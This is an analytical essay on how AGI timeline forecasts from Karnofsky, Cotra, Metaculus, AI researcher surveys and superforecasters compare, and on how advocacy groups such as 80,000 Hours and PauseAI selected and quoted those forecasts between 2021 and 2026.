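| Cotra's model | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| "Semi-informative priors" | 8% | 13% | 20% |

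The last row comes from an Open Philanthropy report that based its forecast only on how long people had been trying to build transformative AI, how much labor and computing power they had put in, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. It gave a 13% chance of transformative AI by 2060, far below Karnofsky's 50%. He used the report to argue that transformative AI arriving early shouldn't be surprising, even judging from very little information. He did not average its forecast with the other rows.

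Compared with the researchers' forecasts in the HLMI row, Karnofsky's probability was the same for 2060 and slightly lower for 2100. His figure for 2036, "more than 10%", was lower than theirs if it meant something like 12% and the same if it meant 20%. He said his probabilities weren't far from those of AI researchers, which was accurate for the HLMI question.

Karnofsky was less helpful on the FAOL question. He mentioned that "slightly differently phrased questions", which a minority of respondents had answered, produced much later estimates, but he didn't give the dates. The 50% date for FAOL was 2138, 78 years after his own. Readers probably wouldn't have guessed such a large gap from "slightly". He deserves credit for mentioning the question, since most of the later articles Adamczewski checked left it out.

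The survey was also five years old by then, but researchers' expectations had hardly changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, the same year as Karnofsky. Those who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, 16 years after his. A straight line through AI Impacts' 2022 dates for HLMI gives a 19% chance by 2036. Most of the surveys from before and after the series thus support his comparison.

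Karnofsky did not present this agreement as proof, writing that although his claims contradicted no expert consensus, no "active, robust expert consensus" supported even a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He saw signs that AI researchers had not thought hard about the question, and said nobody specialized in answering it. A sceptic could reply that the discussion was small and insular, and that sensible people should wait for a mature field to form. Karnofsky agreed with that description but argued against waiting, because a mature field might not form in time, and because wider attention was the most likely way to find any fatal flaw in the argument.

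Participants in a training exercise later looked for such flaws. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* found his probabilities reasonable given the reports he cited, and judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of them. This shows that Karnofsky summarized the reports fairly, but it is weaker evidence that the forecasts were right, because Open Philanthropy had produced many of the reports itself.

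### Cotra's estimate from the computing power of brains

Karnofsky found the forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra the most informative of these. Cotra circulated her draft report on "biological anchors" in 2020. *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten post, notes that Open Philanthropy called the report informal, though it was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

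Cotra asked when someone could afford to train an AI system as capable as a human brain. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains the method in plain terms. Training is trial and error on a huge scale, and its cost depends mainly on the size of the system and on how long each attempt at the task takes. Cotra assumed a system about ten times the size of a human brain, to allow for computers being less efficient. She then estimated the amount of computation $C$ needed to train it. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year $t$ when

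$$B(t) \ge C\,p(t),$$

where $B(t)$ is the largest sum a developer could spend on training and $p(t)$ is the price of a unit of useful computation. The price falls as chips and algorithms improve, while the budget grows with the economy and with the commercial importance of AI. Cotra was unsure about every one of these quantities, so she gave each a range of values and calculated a probability for each year.

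When Karnofsky wrote, training on the hardest tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars. Even if budgets reached $1 trillion, the price would have to fall by a factor of a million, which is about twenty halvings. That would take 40 years if the price halved every two years (an invented rate), or 20 years if it halved every year. Modest disagreements about the speed of technical progress therefore change the forecast by decades.

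The length of the task matters nearly as much. A million attempts at an hour-long task cost 3,600 times as much as a million attempts at a one-second task. If costs halve every two years, the same invented rate as before, this difference moves the date by about 24 years. An AI system might learn to write an essay by practising single sentences, which takes less computation, or it might have to practise whole essays. Nobody knew which would be true of scientific research, and Cotra's reviewers disputed this part of the report more than any other.

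According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Cotra's estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 ranged from 2% under her conservative assumptions to 45% under her aggressive ones, with 18% under her best guesses. In a follow-up titled *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the method as a way of setting limits on the date, and said he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard.

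Some critics thought the model's dates were too early, because AI might need ideas that no amount of computing power can replace. Others thought they were too late, because researchers might find methods that need much less computing power than brute-force training. Karnofsky found the second group more convincing, but he kept his own probabilities close to Cotra's because he preferred to err on the conservative side. His published forecast was therefore probably somewhat later than his reading of the arguments implied.

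### Metaculus in late 2021 and Cotra's revision

Metaculus users' forecast for AGI was close to Karnofsky's. Their median moved later during 2021 and stood at mid-2057 early in 2022, about three years before his 50% year. Their median for the weak AGI question was 2047 in October 2021. Karnofsky's date was later than both, but he was forecasting the automation of scientific research, which is probably harder than passing Metaculus's four tests, even with the model car included. Given that difference, the three-year gap on the AGI question is too small to mean much.

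This agreement lasted only a few months. In the spring of 2022 the Metaculus dates began to move sharply earlier, and later that year Cotra revised her own forecast. Hadshar lists Cotra's 50% year as 2050 in the 2020 forecast and 2040 in the 2022 one. Cotra's probability for 2036, the year Karnofsky had used since 2016, rose from about 15% to about 35%.

Cotra shortened her timeline by ten years mainly because she came to think transformative AI would have to do less. She had previously pictured a system that could do nearly all the work of a scientist at a computer. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would quickly learn to do the rest. Programming and running experiments also seemed easier to learn from short, low-compute attempts, which lowered her estimate of the compute needed for training. Only part of the shift came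 from faster progress than she had expected.

Later assessments of the 2020 report have praised its reasoning more than the date it forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, another Astral Codex Ten post, credits Cotra with foreseeing how much AI would gain from larger training runs, but finds that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". In her short-range forecasts, Cotra overestimated AI's scores on most of the benchmarks she forecast for the end of 2025. But in March 2026 she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her predictions about software engineering from that January already felt "much too conservative".

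## Appeals made as forecasts shortened, 2022 and 2023

At the start of 2022, an advocate who wanted a date for human-level AI could cite Karnofsky, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016, or the Metaculus AGI question. All three gave a year between 2057 and 2061. By the end of October, forecasts ranged from 2028 for weak AGI on Metaculus to 2060 among AI researchers and superforecasters. Almost any date in an appeal was now earlier than one forecast and later than another, so how urgent AGI seemed depended largely on which source the writer chose.

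### A fire alarm in April 2022

*[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) was posted on the forum LessWrong no later than 8 April 2022, within days of Google's PaLM and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Its author gave a more than 30% chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" in only three to seven years. The author wanted the leaders of effective altruism (EA) to switch the movement to advocacy among AI researchers, starting with a push for limits on computing power.

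Early replies to the post quote a stronger original opening, which called it "quite likely" that a fast takeoff had begun and put AGI two to five years away. The author then lowered the probability, lengthened the timeline and replaced AGI with a vaguer event. Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) quoted the milder version, bringing it to the economics blog's much wider readership.

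The post cites neither Metaculus nor any survey. One reader objected that the Metaculus forecast had hardly moved. The author replied that the post was for people who could judge the new papers themselves, without "a moving average of experts which may take months to update". Other readers checked the weak AGI question and found that its median had moved from 2043 to 2039 in a week. The forecast gave a 25% chance of weak AGI by April 2029, close to the author's figure. One of these readers added that the forecast dates for the harder AGI question were about a decade later.

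Few people raising the alarm gave even this much to check. Gaensbauer (2022), in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, had read dozens of effective altruists who were newly convinced that AGI was near, and found that they almost never gave numbers. A reply on 20 April listed the Metaculus forecasts for both questions, which makes a second comparison possible twelve days after the post:

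| Forecast | Chance by April 2029 | Year of 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The retracted post | over 30% | 2029 or earlier |
| Metaculus, weak AGI, about 9 April | 25% | 2030 |
| Metaculus, weak AGI, 20 April | about 38% | about 2027 |
| Metaculus, AGI, 20 April | under 25% | about 2035 |
| AI Impacts survey, HLMI, summer 2022 | about 10% | about 2043 |

(The approximate figures lie on straight lines between published points.)

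When the post appeared, its timeline was slightly shorter than the weak AGI forecast. Less than two weeks later it was slightly longer, because Metaculus users had shortened theirs. It was about 14 years shorter than AI researchers' timeline for HLMI, though HLMI is a harder event than the one in the post. The AGI question is probably the fairest comparison, since the author later described the claim as being about "roughly-human AGI". The post's timeline was about six years shorter than the forecast on that question.

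The author retracted the call to action on 10 April, describing the post as "rash and ill-conceived", but kept the probability. Three objections seem to have influenced the decision. Several readers said the post had no plan. Others feared that a successful alarm would lead governments to pass hasty, badly aimed bans. A third group said the claim couldn't be proved wrong, because it named no measurable event and left its author "baseball fields worth of wiggle room". The author accepted this last criticism but still rejected the critic's much lower probability. In the retraction note, the author added that AGI built from such models might not improve itself quickly, and fast self-improvement had been the main reason for an alarm.

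The retraction is therefore not evidence that the timeline was wrong, but it does show that a date alone is a weak guide to what to do. One reader agreed that timelines were short but drew the opposite conclusion about how to respond, citing Karnofsky's view that a fast transition favors direct work on alignment and on AI companies' practices over mass advocacy.

### 80,000 Hours' problem profile

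In August 2022, 80,000 Hours published *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), its longest problem profile so far. Hilton wrote it for readers who had spent some time on the charity's website but knew little about effective altruism, and encouraged them to consider careers in reducing AI risk. In the summary, Hilton forecast "substantial progress in AI in the next few decades", potentially to the point where machines outperform people at many or all tasks. This forecast can't be scored because it has no probability or specific date.

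The profile's first main section argues that many AI experts see a real chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and its second describes how fast AI is improving. The discussion of dates is in the second section and takes up less than five minutes of the roughly two-and-a-half-hour audio version. Hilton's list of the best arguments against the profile's conclusions begins with the argument that there might be a lot of time left to work on the problem.

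*Summary of 80k's AI problem profile*, a reader's condensed version from some months later, describes the evidence on dates as "reports and surveys". It mentions that one report's author, almost certainly Cotra, had recently revised her predictions, but doesn't mention Metaculus. It concludes that there is a "nontrivial chance" of transformative AI within 15 years.

Fifteen years from August 2022 is 2037. Epoch AI lists the 2022 survey at 12% by 2030 and 40% by 2050, or about 22% by 2037 by linear interpolation. Cotra's revised forecast was about 35% by 2036. For the Metaculus AGI question, Epoch AI recorded 29% by 2030 and a median of 2039 on 11 October, or roughly 45% by 2037. The superforecasters gave the lowest figure, 5% by 2035. "Nontrivial" fits all four, so the profile's claim was no stronger than any of these forecasts. Anyone who believed Cotra or Metaculus would normally have used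 stronger wording.

The profile's wording on timelines did not change as the forecasts shortened. Between the end of October 2022 and late March 2023, the Metaculus date for AGI moved from 2040 to about 2033. Hilton updated the profile on 28 March 2023 but kept the phrase "the next few decades" in its summary. A newsletter introducing the profile that spring used "the coming decades". The stated chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe within 100 years fell from around 10% in the original profile to around 1% in the update, which was Hilton's personal guess. The update added that other staff's estimates ranged up to 55%, with a median of 15%.

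On timing, the largest provider of career advice in the field was more cautious than the forecasters whose work it drew on. The phrase in its profile, "the next few decades", covers both 2033 and 2060, so it was very unlikely to be proved wrong. But the difference between those dates matters for career advice, because a first-year student who expects AGI in 2033 has good reason to skip a doctorate that would make sense if AGI were coming in 2060.

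### One claim in October 2022

Suppose an organization had written at the end of October 2022 that human-level AI was as likely as not by 2035. The sentence is invented, but the forecasts are real:

| Forecast | Event | 50% year | The 2035 claim is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | weak AGI | 2028 | 7 years behind |
| Metaculus | AGI | 2040 | 5 years ahead |
| Cotra | transformative AI | 2040 | 5 years ahead |
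| Tournament, all experts | four tests of advanced AI | 2046 | 11 years ahead |
| Tournament, superforecasters | four tests of advanced AI | 2060 | 25 years ahead |
| AI Impacts survey | HLMI | 2060 | 25 years ahead |
| AI Impacts survey | full automation of labor | 2164 | 129 years ahead |

An honest check of the claim could have led a critic to call it reckless and a supporter to call it cautious. The same is true of claims stated as probabilities. A claim of 20% by 2030 would have been 9 points below the Metaculus figure for AGI and 8 points above AI researchers' figure for HLMI. It would also have been twenty times the superforecasters' figure, since, according to Hadshar, they gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed.

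Some of the spread arises because the forecasts are about different events. Cotra's 50% year was the same as the Metaculus AGI question's, but she was forecasting something far more dramatic. In a Future of Life Institute interview dated 27 October 2022, *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, she defined transformative AI as systems able to speed up economic growth tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. The Metaculus question could resolve without any effect on the economy.

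On growth, the superforecasters disagreed with Cotra far more than the table suggests. Hadshar reports that in the survey after the tournament, they gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any single year by 2070. The tournament's experts gave 16%. These forecasts were about actual growth, whereas Cotra asked what AI could do if companies put it to its most profitable use, and regulation or slow adoption could keep growth below that potential. Still, it is hard to explain the gap between Cotra's 50% by 2040 and the superforecasters' 3.8% by 2070 by slow adoption alone.

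A writer who said only that "forecasters expect transformative AI by 2040" would have quoted Cotra correctly but left out a group of forecasters who thought such AI very unlikely within their lifetimes.

### Weak AGI quoted as AGI

An appeal could most easily mislead with an accurate number by citing the date from Metaculus's weak AGI question and dropping the word "weak". In October 2022, it could have cited a Metaculus forecast of AGI by 2028 and linked to a page showing that year, but the site's users gave 2040 on the question Metaculus calls general AI. Readers would have expected AGI in five or six years, while the harder question implied about seventeen.

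Leong's appeal of April 2022 gave what was evidently the weak AGI date as the date of "the first AGI". The Decoder, a news outlet and not a safety organization, did this more clearly in a 2023 headline saying that Metaculus predicted "human-like AI by 2026", which was the weak AGI date. The article itself also gave the later date for the AGI question.

"Human-like" was a poor description of what the forecasters were predicting, because a system could pass all four tests in the weak AGI question, including the school mathematics exam and the Atari game, and still be unable to do an office job.

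Metaculus users didn't expect real AGI to follow soon after the weak kind. Their medians for the two were 12 years apart in October 2022 and almost six years apart the next spring. A writer who substitutes the weak date because they expect a short gap holds a reasonable view, but has to argue for it.

Quoting the forecast fairly takes very little space. The person who answered Gaensbauer in April 2022 began with two sentences of caution, warning that "meeting the named criteria would not replace all human tasks" and that new forecasters had recently joined. They then listed both questions with the median and middle range for each, so readers could choose the event they cared about.

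### The pause campaign of 2023

The best-known appeal of 2023 was the March open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gave neither a year nor a probability for AGI, so it can't be scored.

PauseAI, a campaign group founded that year, supports the letter's demand and argues mainly from the size of the risk. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* opens by stating that AI researchers on average see a 14% chance of "very bad outcomes", such as human extinction, once someone builds superintelligent AI. PauseAI asks readers whether they would board a test flight that the plane's engineers gave a 14% chance of crashing.

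The 14% matches the mean answer in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, but AI Impacts had asked about the long-run effects of HLMI, which only has to outdo human workers. PauseAI applies the answer to AI "vastly more intelligent than humans", a change much like the one others made to the weak AGI date. The mean also depends heavily on the most worried respondents. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* gives the median in several surveys as between 2% and 5%, and reports that a quarter of the researchers surveyed in 2022 put the risk at zero. But 48% of them put it at 10% or more, so PauseAI didn't have to exaggerate to show that many researchers were worried.

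The aeroplane analogy also adds urgency that is not in the survey, because a passenger at the gate has to decide now. The researchers behind the 14% figure gave even odds of HLMI by 2060, so by their estimate the flight was probably decades away. One can accept their estimate of the danger and reject their date, as many campaigners did after GPT-4. But then the researchers' authority supports only the claim about risk, and the case for stopping *immediately* needs other evidence.

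### Did past revisions predict further ones?

Advocates had a good answer to anyone who cited the 2060 forecasts against them. Forecasts had been moving earlier, so a writer who matched the latest one would soon be out of date, and it made sense to give an earlier date. *Broad timelines* quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner on how far the discussion had shifted. Before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant AGI in 10 to 20 years, and by 2026 many people known for "long" timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

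Some of the tournament's superforecasters also found the argument persuasive. One team noted that AI research had recently reached milestones faster than expected. Hadshar shows that another team listed several revisions as reasons for a higher forecast: Cotra had moved her date earlier, Metaculus had moved by 15 years in a few months, and the AI Impacts timeline had become "about eight years shorter" since 2016. Most of those eight years had passed between the two surveys, so the team was counting elapsed time as evidence of faster progress.

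As a matter of logic, past revisions shouldn't tell you which way the next one will go. Let $p_{\text{now}}$ be a forecaster's probability of AGI by some fixed year, and $p_{\text{later}}$ the probability they will give after the next batch of news. A consistent forecaster has

$$p_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_{\text{later}}\right],$$

so the probability today equals the average of what they expect to say later. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% by 2035, but thinks there is an 80% chance that next year's models will raise this to 40% and a 20% chance that they will lower it to 20%. The average is 36%, and the forecaster should say 36% now. Anyone who can predict their own revision has already learned something and failed to use it.

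So the argument works only if forecasters react too slowly. That is possible, and people who answer surveys quickly or leave old forecasts standing on a website probably do. But a run of revisions in one direction doesn't prove it. If AI keeps doing better than expected, careful forecasters will move earlier several times in a row, just as a fair coin sometimes lands heads several times in a row. (The equation applies to probabilities. A median date can drift later simply because time passes and nothing happens.)

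In spring 2022, the retracted post said that AI experts would "inevitably be updating" on the new papers. One reader in the same thread complained that the 2016 survey was out of date and expected a new one to give a median earlier than 2060. AI Impacts surveyed researchers that summer, which provided an unusually clean test of these predictions, and the median date barely moved from the 2016 survey. Another reader later wrote that the first reader's comment had turned out to be "mostly wrong".

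By October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, the researchers' date had moved up to 2047. The people who predicted a revision were right about the direction but a year and a half too early, and the revision took new evidence that nobody in the thread had seen. Those who expected researchers to catch up with Metaculus were still wrong, because its forecast for AGI was by then in the early 2030s, about 15 years earlier than the researchers' date.

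Expecting forecasts to keep moving earlier has an equally mixed record on Metaculus itself. Anyone who expected this of the weak AGI date after August 2020 was badly wrong, since by October 2021 the date was 15 years later. In April 2022 the same expectation would have been correct within two weeks. The author who dismissed Metaculus as a slow moving average saw its median reach 2032 by 20 April and 2028 by October, though the alarm on LessWrong may have helped to move it, which makes this a weaker success. The expectation failed again in spring 2023. Over the next three years the weak AGI date moved later, and the AGI date moved only eleven months earlier.

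Another way to check whether forecasters react slowly is to see whether they usually expected past advances to come later than they did. The evidence is mixed. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* describes a team of forecasters who predicted in August 2021 that AI would need more than four years to solve half the problems in a hard mathematics benchmark. Google's Minerva did it in less than one year. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which reviewed 32 milestones from the 2016 researcher survey after ChatGPT came out, judged the researchers' forecasts "just right" overall. If those forecasts weren't late on average, advocates had no general lag to correct.

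History doesn't settle whether experts' forecasts tend to be too early or too late, either. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) recalls that Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, and then flew two years later. One of the superforecaster teams said, by contrast, that AI had a 75-year history of predictions that were too early.

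Cotra's revision, often the first example advocates give, is weaker than it seems because her new median of 2040 was within the range in her 2020 report. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the 2020 medians as 2040 under aggressive assumptions, 2050 for her best guess and 2090 under conservative assumptions. Her median moved partly because she changed her mind about what transformative AI would need to do.

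The revisions were also not independent evidence. *Timelines to Transformative AI* found that many of the published forecasts rest on common assumptions about scaling, meaning what larger models and more computing power will achieve. When a large new model does well, forecasters who share those assumptions all revise their forecasts together. Five revisions in a month may therefore contain little more information than one, and someone who has already accounted for the model and then adjusts again for the trend in forecasts is counting the same model twice.

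Reports also tend to exaggerate how much forecasts have changed. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* covered the 13-year change in the researcher survey under a subheading stating that human-level AI "may arrive decades earlier than expected".

One version of the argument was sound in early 2023. The latest researcher survey predated ChatGPT, other forecasters had since moved to much earlier dates, and researchers would probably do the same when surveyed again. A writer could have made this case openly by quoting 2060 as the last published figure and giving an earlier date as a personal forecast.

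## 80,000 Hours and the case for AGI by 2030, 2025

In 2022, 80,000 Hours told prospective recruits only that they should expect substantial progress in AI "in the next few decades". On 20 March 2025, Bowerman (2025) wrote in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it was "plausible" that frontier AI companies would develop AGI by 2030. The charity would therefore concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well.

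80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, and its ranking of causes stayed the same, but it planned to offer less help to people focused on other problems. It would publish almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AGI, do little or no research into careers in other causes, and list fewer jobs outside AI. Its old articles on subjects such as animal welfare and global health would remain available.

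The announcement gave no probability and said that AGI by 2030 was "far from guaranteed". As support, it cited Metaculus, an Epoch AI analysis of the limits on scaling, the views of AI company insiders, and a discussion of the arguments by the research group Convergence Analysis. It didn't mention the AI Impacts survey or the superforecasters, whose forecast dates were much later.

The claim is too vague to score. 80,000 Hours said it planned to identify signs that the new strategy was failing. One reader asked it to make those signs specific and public, for example by promising to return to its broader work if AI investment or benchmark scores fell short of a stated level by 2030.

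### Todd's argument and his odds

The same month, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote *The case for AGI by 2030* as the first chapter of a guide for newcomers. The chapter included a probability, and his argument had two steps.

First, the inputs to AI were growing very fast. Developers used about four times as much computing power for training each year, and better algorithms made each unit go about three times as far. Multiplied together, that is a twelvefold yearly increase in effective computing power, or

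$$12^5 \approx 250{,}000$$

over five years. Todd rounded this to 300,000, the same increase that separated GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, from GPT-4. Developers had also begun training models to reason, and the software tasks that AI could complete were getting longer. On the current trend they would reach several weeks of human work by 2028.

Second, this growth could not continue much beyond 2030, because money, chips, electricity and researchers would all start to run short between about 2028 and 2032. If AI could not speed up its own development by then, progress would slow, and the yearly chance of reaching AGI would fall.

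Todd described two futures, one with transformative AI by around 2030 and one with a slowdown. He considered them about equally likely, though his estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day. He thought anyone who put the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10% was clearly overconfident.

The 50% estimate was for AI that could have transformative effects, especially by contributing to AI research. Todd warned that it might well take longer to develop AI that could do almost all remote work more cheaply than people. Many readers would call only the second kind AGI, and the article's title doesn't specify which kind the estimate is for.

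One of Todd's calculations also overstated the slowdown. He wrote that if computing power and algorithms improved by 50% a year instead of tripling, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. If both triple each year, the combined gain is ninefold a year, or a factor of 243 in two and a half years. If each grows by 50%, the combined gain is a factor of 2.25 a year, and the same leap takes about seven years. The figure of 14 is roughly right only if the combined growth is 50% a year. If the leap takes seven years, AGI is more likely to arrive in the early and middle 2030s than the article implied. Todd's rewritten version, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, gives five to seven years for progress that used to take two.

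A claim of 50% by the end of 2030 compares with the forecasts available that month as follows:

| Forecast | Chance by end of 2030 | 50% year | Todd's claim is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AGI, February 2025 | about 52% | 2030 | level |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 31% | 2041 | 11 years ahead |
| AI researchers, HLMI, October 2023 | just under 20% | 2047 | 17 years ahead |
| Superforecasters, four tests, October 2022 | under 5% | 2060 | 30 years ahead |

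(The Metaculus figure lies on a straight line between published points.)

Todd was forecasting an easier event than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so part of the 17-year gap comes from the different definitions. The three forecasts that gave later dates were also 17 to 29 months old when Todd made his. Of the groups compared, only Metaculus users had answered after the first reasoning models came out, and their forecast was almost identical to Todd's.

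### Five groups of experts

Todd did something very unusual for outreach and published a comparison of his own. Todd (2025), in *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, the review cited above as *Shrinking AGI timelines*, collected the dates of five groups and listed the faults of each. 80,000 Hours gave the year in which each group saw a 25% chance of AGI:

| Group | 25% year | Why Todd discounted it |
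|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, January 2025 | 2026 | They gain from hype, have no forecasting expertise, and were too optimistic before |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | about 2032 | They aren't forecasters, and some of their answers were inconsistent or already wrong |
| Metaculus users, January 2025 | 2027 | They seem unusually interested in AI, and skill at near-term questions may not carry over |
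| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | They know less about AI, and answered before the boom of 2023 |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | about 2029 | As for other forecasters, with more selection for thinking AI important |

He concluded that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion, though many experts expected it much later, and that no group was reliable enough to rule it in or out. He preferred to reason from trends in computing power and algorithms.

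The conclusion follows from the table, but three of the five groups give at least a 25% chance of AGI before 2030, and Todd says all three were selected for optimism about AI or interest in it. The two broader groups give later dates. Using a 25% threshold also makes the groups look closer together. The dates from researchers and Metaculus users are five years apart in the table, but about sixteen years apart at 50%.

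Some rows of the table are weaker than they look. Todd doesn't explain how he got 2026 as the date by which company leaders see a 25% chance of AGI. They were saying that it would arrive in two to five years and hadn't given a 25% chance for any date. Todd lists the superforecasters and Samotsvety as using Metaculus's definition, but the superforecasters' tournament had replaced that definition's model car task with an Atari game, and Samotsvety used its own Turing test. The researchers' date of 2032 depends on averaging their probabilities. In Adamczewski's version, they don't reach even 20% until 2048, which would put them close to the superforecasters.

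The table also leaves out the survey answer closest to Todd's main concern, AI that could contribute to AI research. The median researcher had given a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Todd reports this figure in the text and reasonably adds that AI could speed up research before it could do the whole job, but the figure supports his case much less than 25% by 2032 does.

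### From 50 years to five

Both the article and the review include a graph with a caption stating that the mean Metaculus estimate of the time until AGI fell from 50 years to five over a four-year period.

The accompanying text describes a four-part definition that includes robotics, so the graph must show Metaculus's AGI question and not the weak one. The text also describes the starting figure as a median from 2020. Metaculus opened the question on 23 August 2020, so that figure can only come from the last four months of the year.

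The five years must be a median too. In February 2025, forecasters put a quarter of the probability before October 2026, half before April 2030 and three-quarters before April 2038. They also put 1.7% after the year 2199. Suppose AGI always arrived at the earliest moment each of these ranges allows. The mean wait, in years, would then be

$$0.25(0) + 0.25(1.6) + 0.25(5.1) + 0.233(13.2) + 0.017(174.9) \approx 7.7.$$

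The true mean was longer still. The median date, April 2030, was five years away, so "mean" in the caption is a mistake.

The 50 years is harder to check. It implies a date around 2070, and the longest wait in any dated reading of the AGI question given above is 35 years, from early 2022. If the median did stand at 2070, it did so in the question's first months, probably with few forecasters. Other starting points give smaller falls:

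| Question and start | Wait at the start | Wait in early 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, 2020, according to Todd | 50 years | 5 years | 45 years |
| AGI, early 2022 | 35 years | 5 years | 30 years |
| AGI, October 2022 | about 17 years | 5 years | 12 years |
| AGI, March 2023 | about 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Weak AGI, early 2020 | about 30 years | 2 years | 28 years |
| Weak AGI, August 2020 | about 12 years | 2 years | 10 years |

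The end point was also favorable. In December 2024 the median had been January 2032, seven years away. The wait for a predicted date gets shorter every year even if nobody changes their forecast, so at least four of Todd's 45 years come only from the passage of time.

Metaculus users' AGI forecasts fell by a dramatic 30 years between early 2022 and early 2025, but most of that fall had happened by the spring of 2023. A newcomer who saw the caption in 2025 could easily have thought that forecasts were still falling by a decade a year.

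Todd's broader statement that every group had shortened its estimates also goes a little beyond his evidence, because he had only one set of forecasts from the tournament superforecasters, made in 2022, and nothing to compare it with.

### The dispute over selective citation

Todd posted the article on the EA Forum, where readers first objected to its opening, which cited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind saying that AGI was near. One reader replied that company heads are under heavy pressure to give short timelines, and that nobody relies on tobacco executives about the safety of tobacco. Another noted that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had given an estimate of two or three years in 2023 and was still giving the same estimate in 2025.

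Others defended Amodei by arguing that his two predictions were about different things. In 2023 he was describing AI that would seem like an educated person in an hour's conversation, and in 2025 he was describing AI that could do original research. Todd said that he was critical of the leaders' forecasts and that his argument didn't depend on them. A critic then asked why Todd had put the forecasts first.

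The more important complaint was that readers hear from an unrepresentative set of experts. The researchers' 50% date for automating every occupation was 2116, and the 2022 superforecasters' date was 2081, but appeals to expert opinion usually omit both. A critic expanded on this in a longer post late in 2025, arguing that people repeat shockingly early guesses because they are interesting, so anyone who relies on the forecasts they happen to come across gets a biased sample. The critic knew of no principled reason to trust a minority with early dates over the majority of researchers and superforecasters, and put the chance of AGI before 2033 at well under 0.1%, but called every such number a guess.

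The critics were right that 2116 seldom appears, and Todd's review omits it too. The review does say that researchers expected the automation of all occupations much later, with a 20% chance by 2079. The survey's headline method implies an earlier date, since a straight line between its published points reaches 20% in about 2057. Todd probably took 2079 from a different way of combining the answers, so he wasn't choosing numbers to make the researchers sound more worried. But readers can't easily compare a 20% date with a 50% date of 2047, and they could miss how far apart the two answers were.

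Todd and his critics each chose one of the superforecasters' forecasts. Todd used 2060, from the tournament's question about four tests. His critics used 2081, which comes from the question about Nick Bostrom and is a point on a curve fitted to answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

Todd mainly replied that the superforecasters had answered in 2022, before ChatGPT, and had already been badly wrong about how fast training runs would grow, and that the researchers had a record of predicting dates that were too late. In 2023 the researchers gave an earlier date than before for when AI would write simple Python code, and even that was too late. He expected them to give earlier dates again in their next answers.

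The first reply is reasonable, and later evidence partly supports it. In 2026 the superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a median of 2047, assuming AGI arrives this century. That was thirteen years earlier than the tournament forecast, and the real shift was probably larger because the LEAP definition was stricter. But 2047 is still seventeen years after 2030. ChatGPT explains some of the gap between Todd and the superforecasters of 2022, but similarly skilled forecasters still disagreed with him after using far better models.

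The second reply is weaker as a general rule. The Python forecast was wrong, but Asterisk's review found no general lag in the researchers' 2016 forecasts. Todd's prediction about the next survey seems to have been correct, judging by the report's subtitle. AI Impacts had already run that survey three months before he wrote.

It is fair to prefer recent forecasts to old ones. For Todd, this is a better defense against the charge of favoring a minority than his doubts about expertise, because he had doubts about the expertise of all five groups. But a writer who prefers recent forecasts must also follow them when they shift to later dates, as they did within months.

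### When Metaculus moved away

The Metaculus median for AGI moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to July 2032 in August and May 2033 in October. A claim of even odds by 2030 matched Metaculus in March but was more than two years earlier than its median by October, though 80,000 Hours had not changed its wording. The probability changed less. Linear interpolation between the published points puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at about 52% in February and about 41% in August, which is still "plausible" in the ordinary sense but no longer even odds.

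80,000 Hours updated its texts slowly and unevenly. In June 2025 its newsletter gave reasons to expect a longer path to AGI and said there was a "good chance" that AGI would not arrive by 2030. About five months later the charity reposted the newsletter with a note that it had not been updated for newer evidence. The charity's announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), kept "AGI by 2030" through January 2026, but the current version says "within the next decade". In a footnote, the charity discloses the change and explains that it now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, with neither period above 50%.

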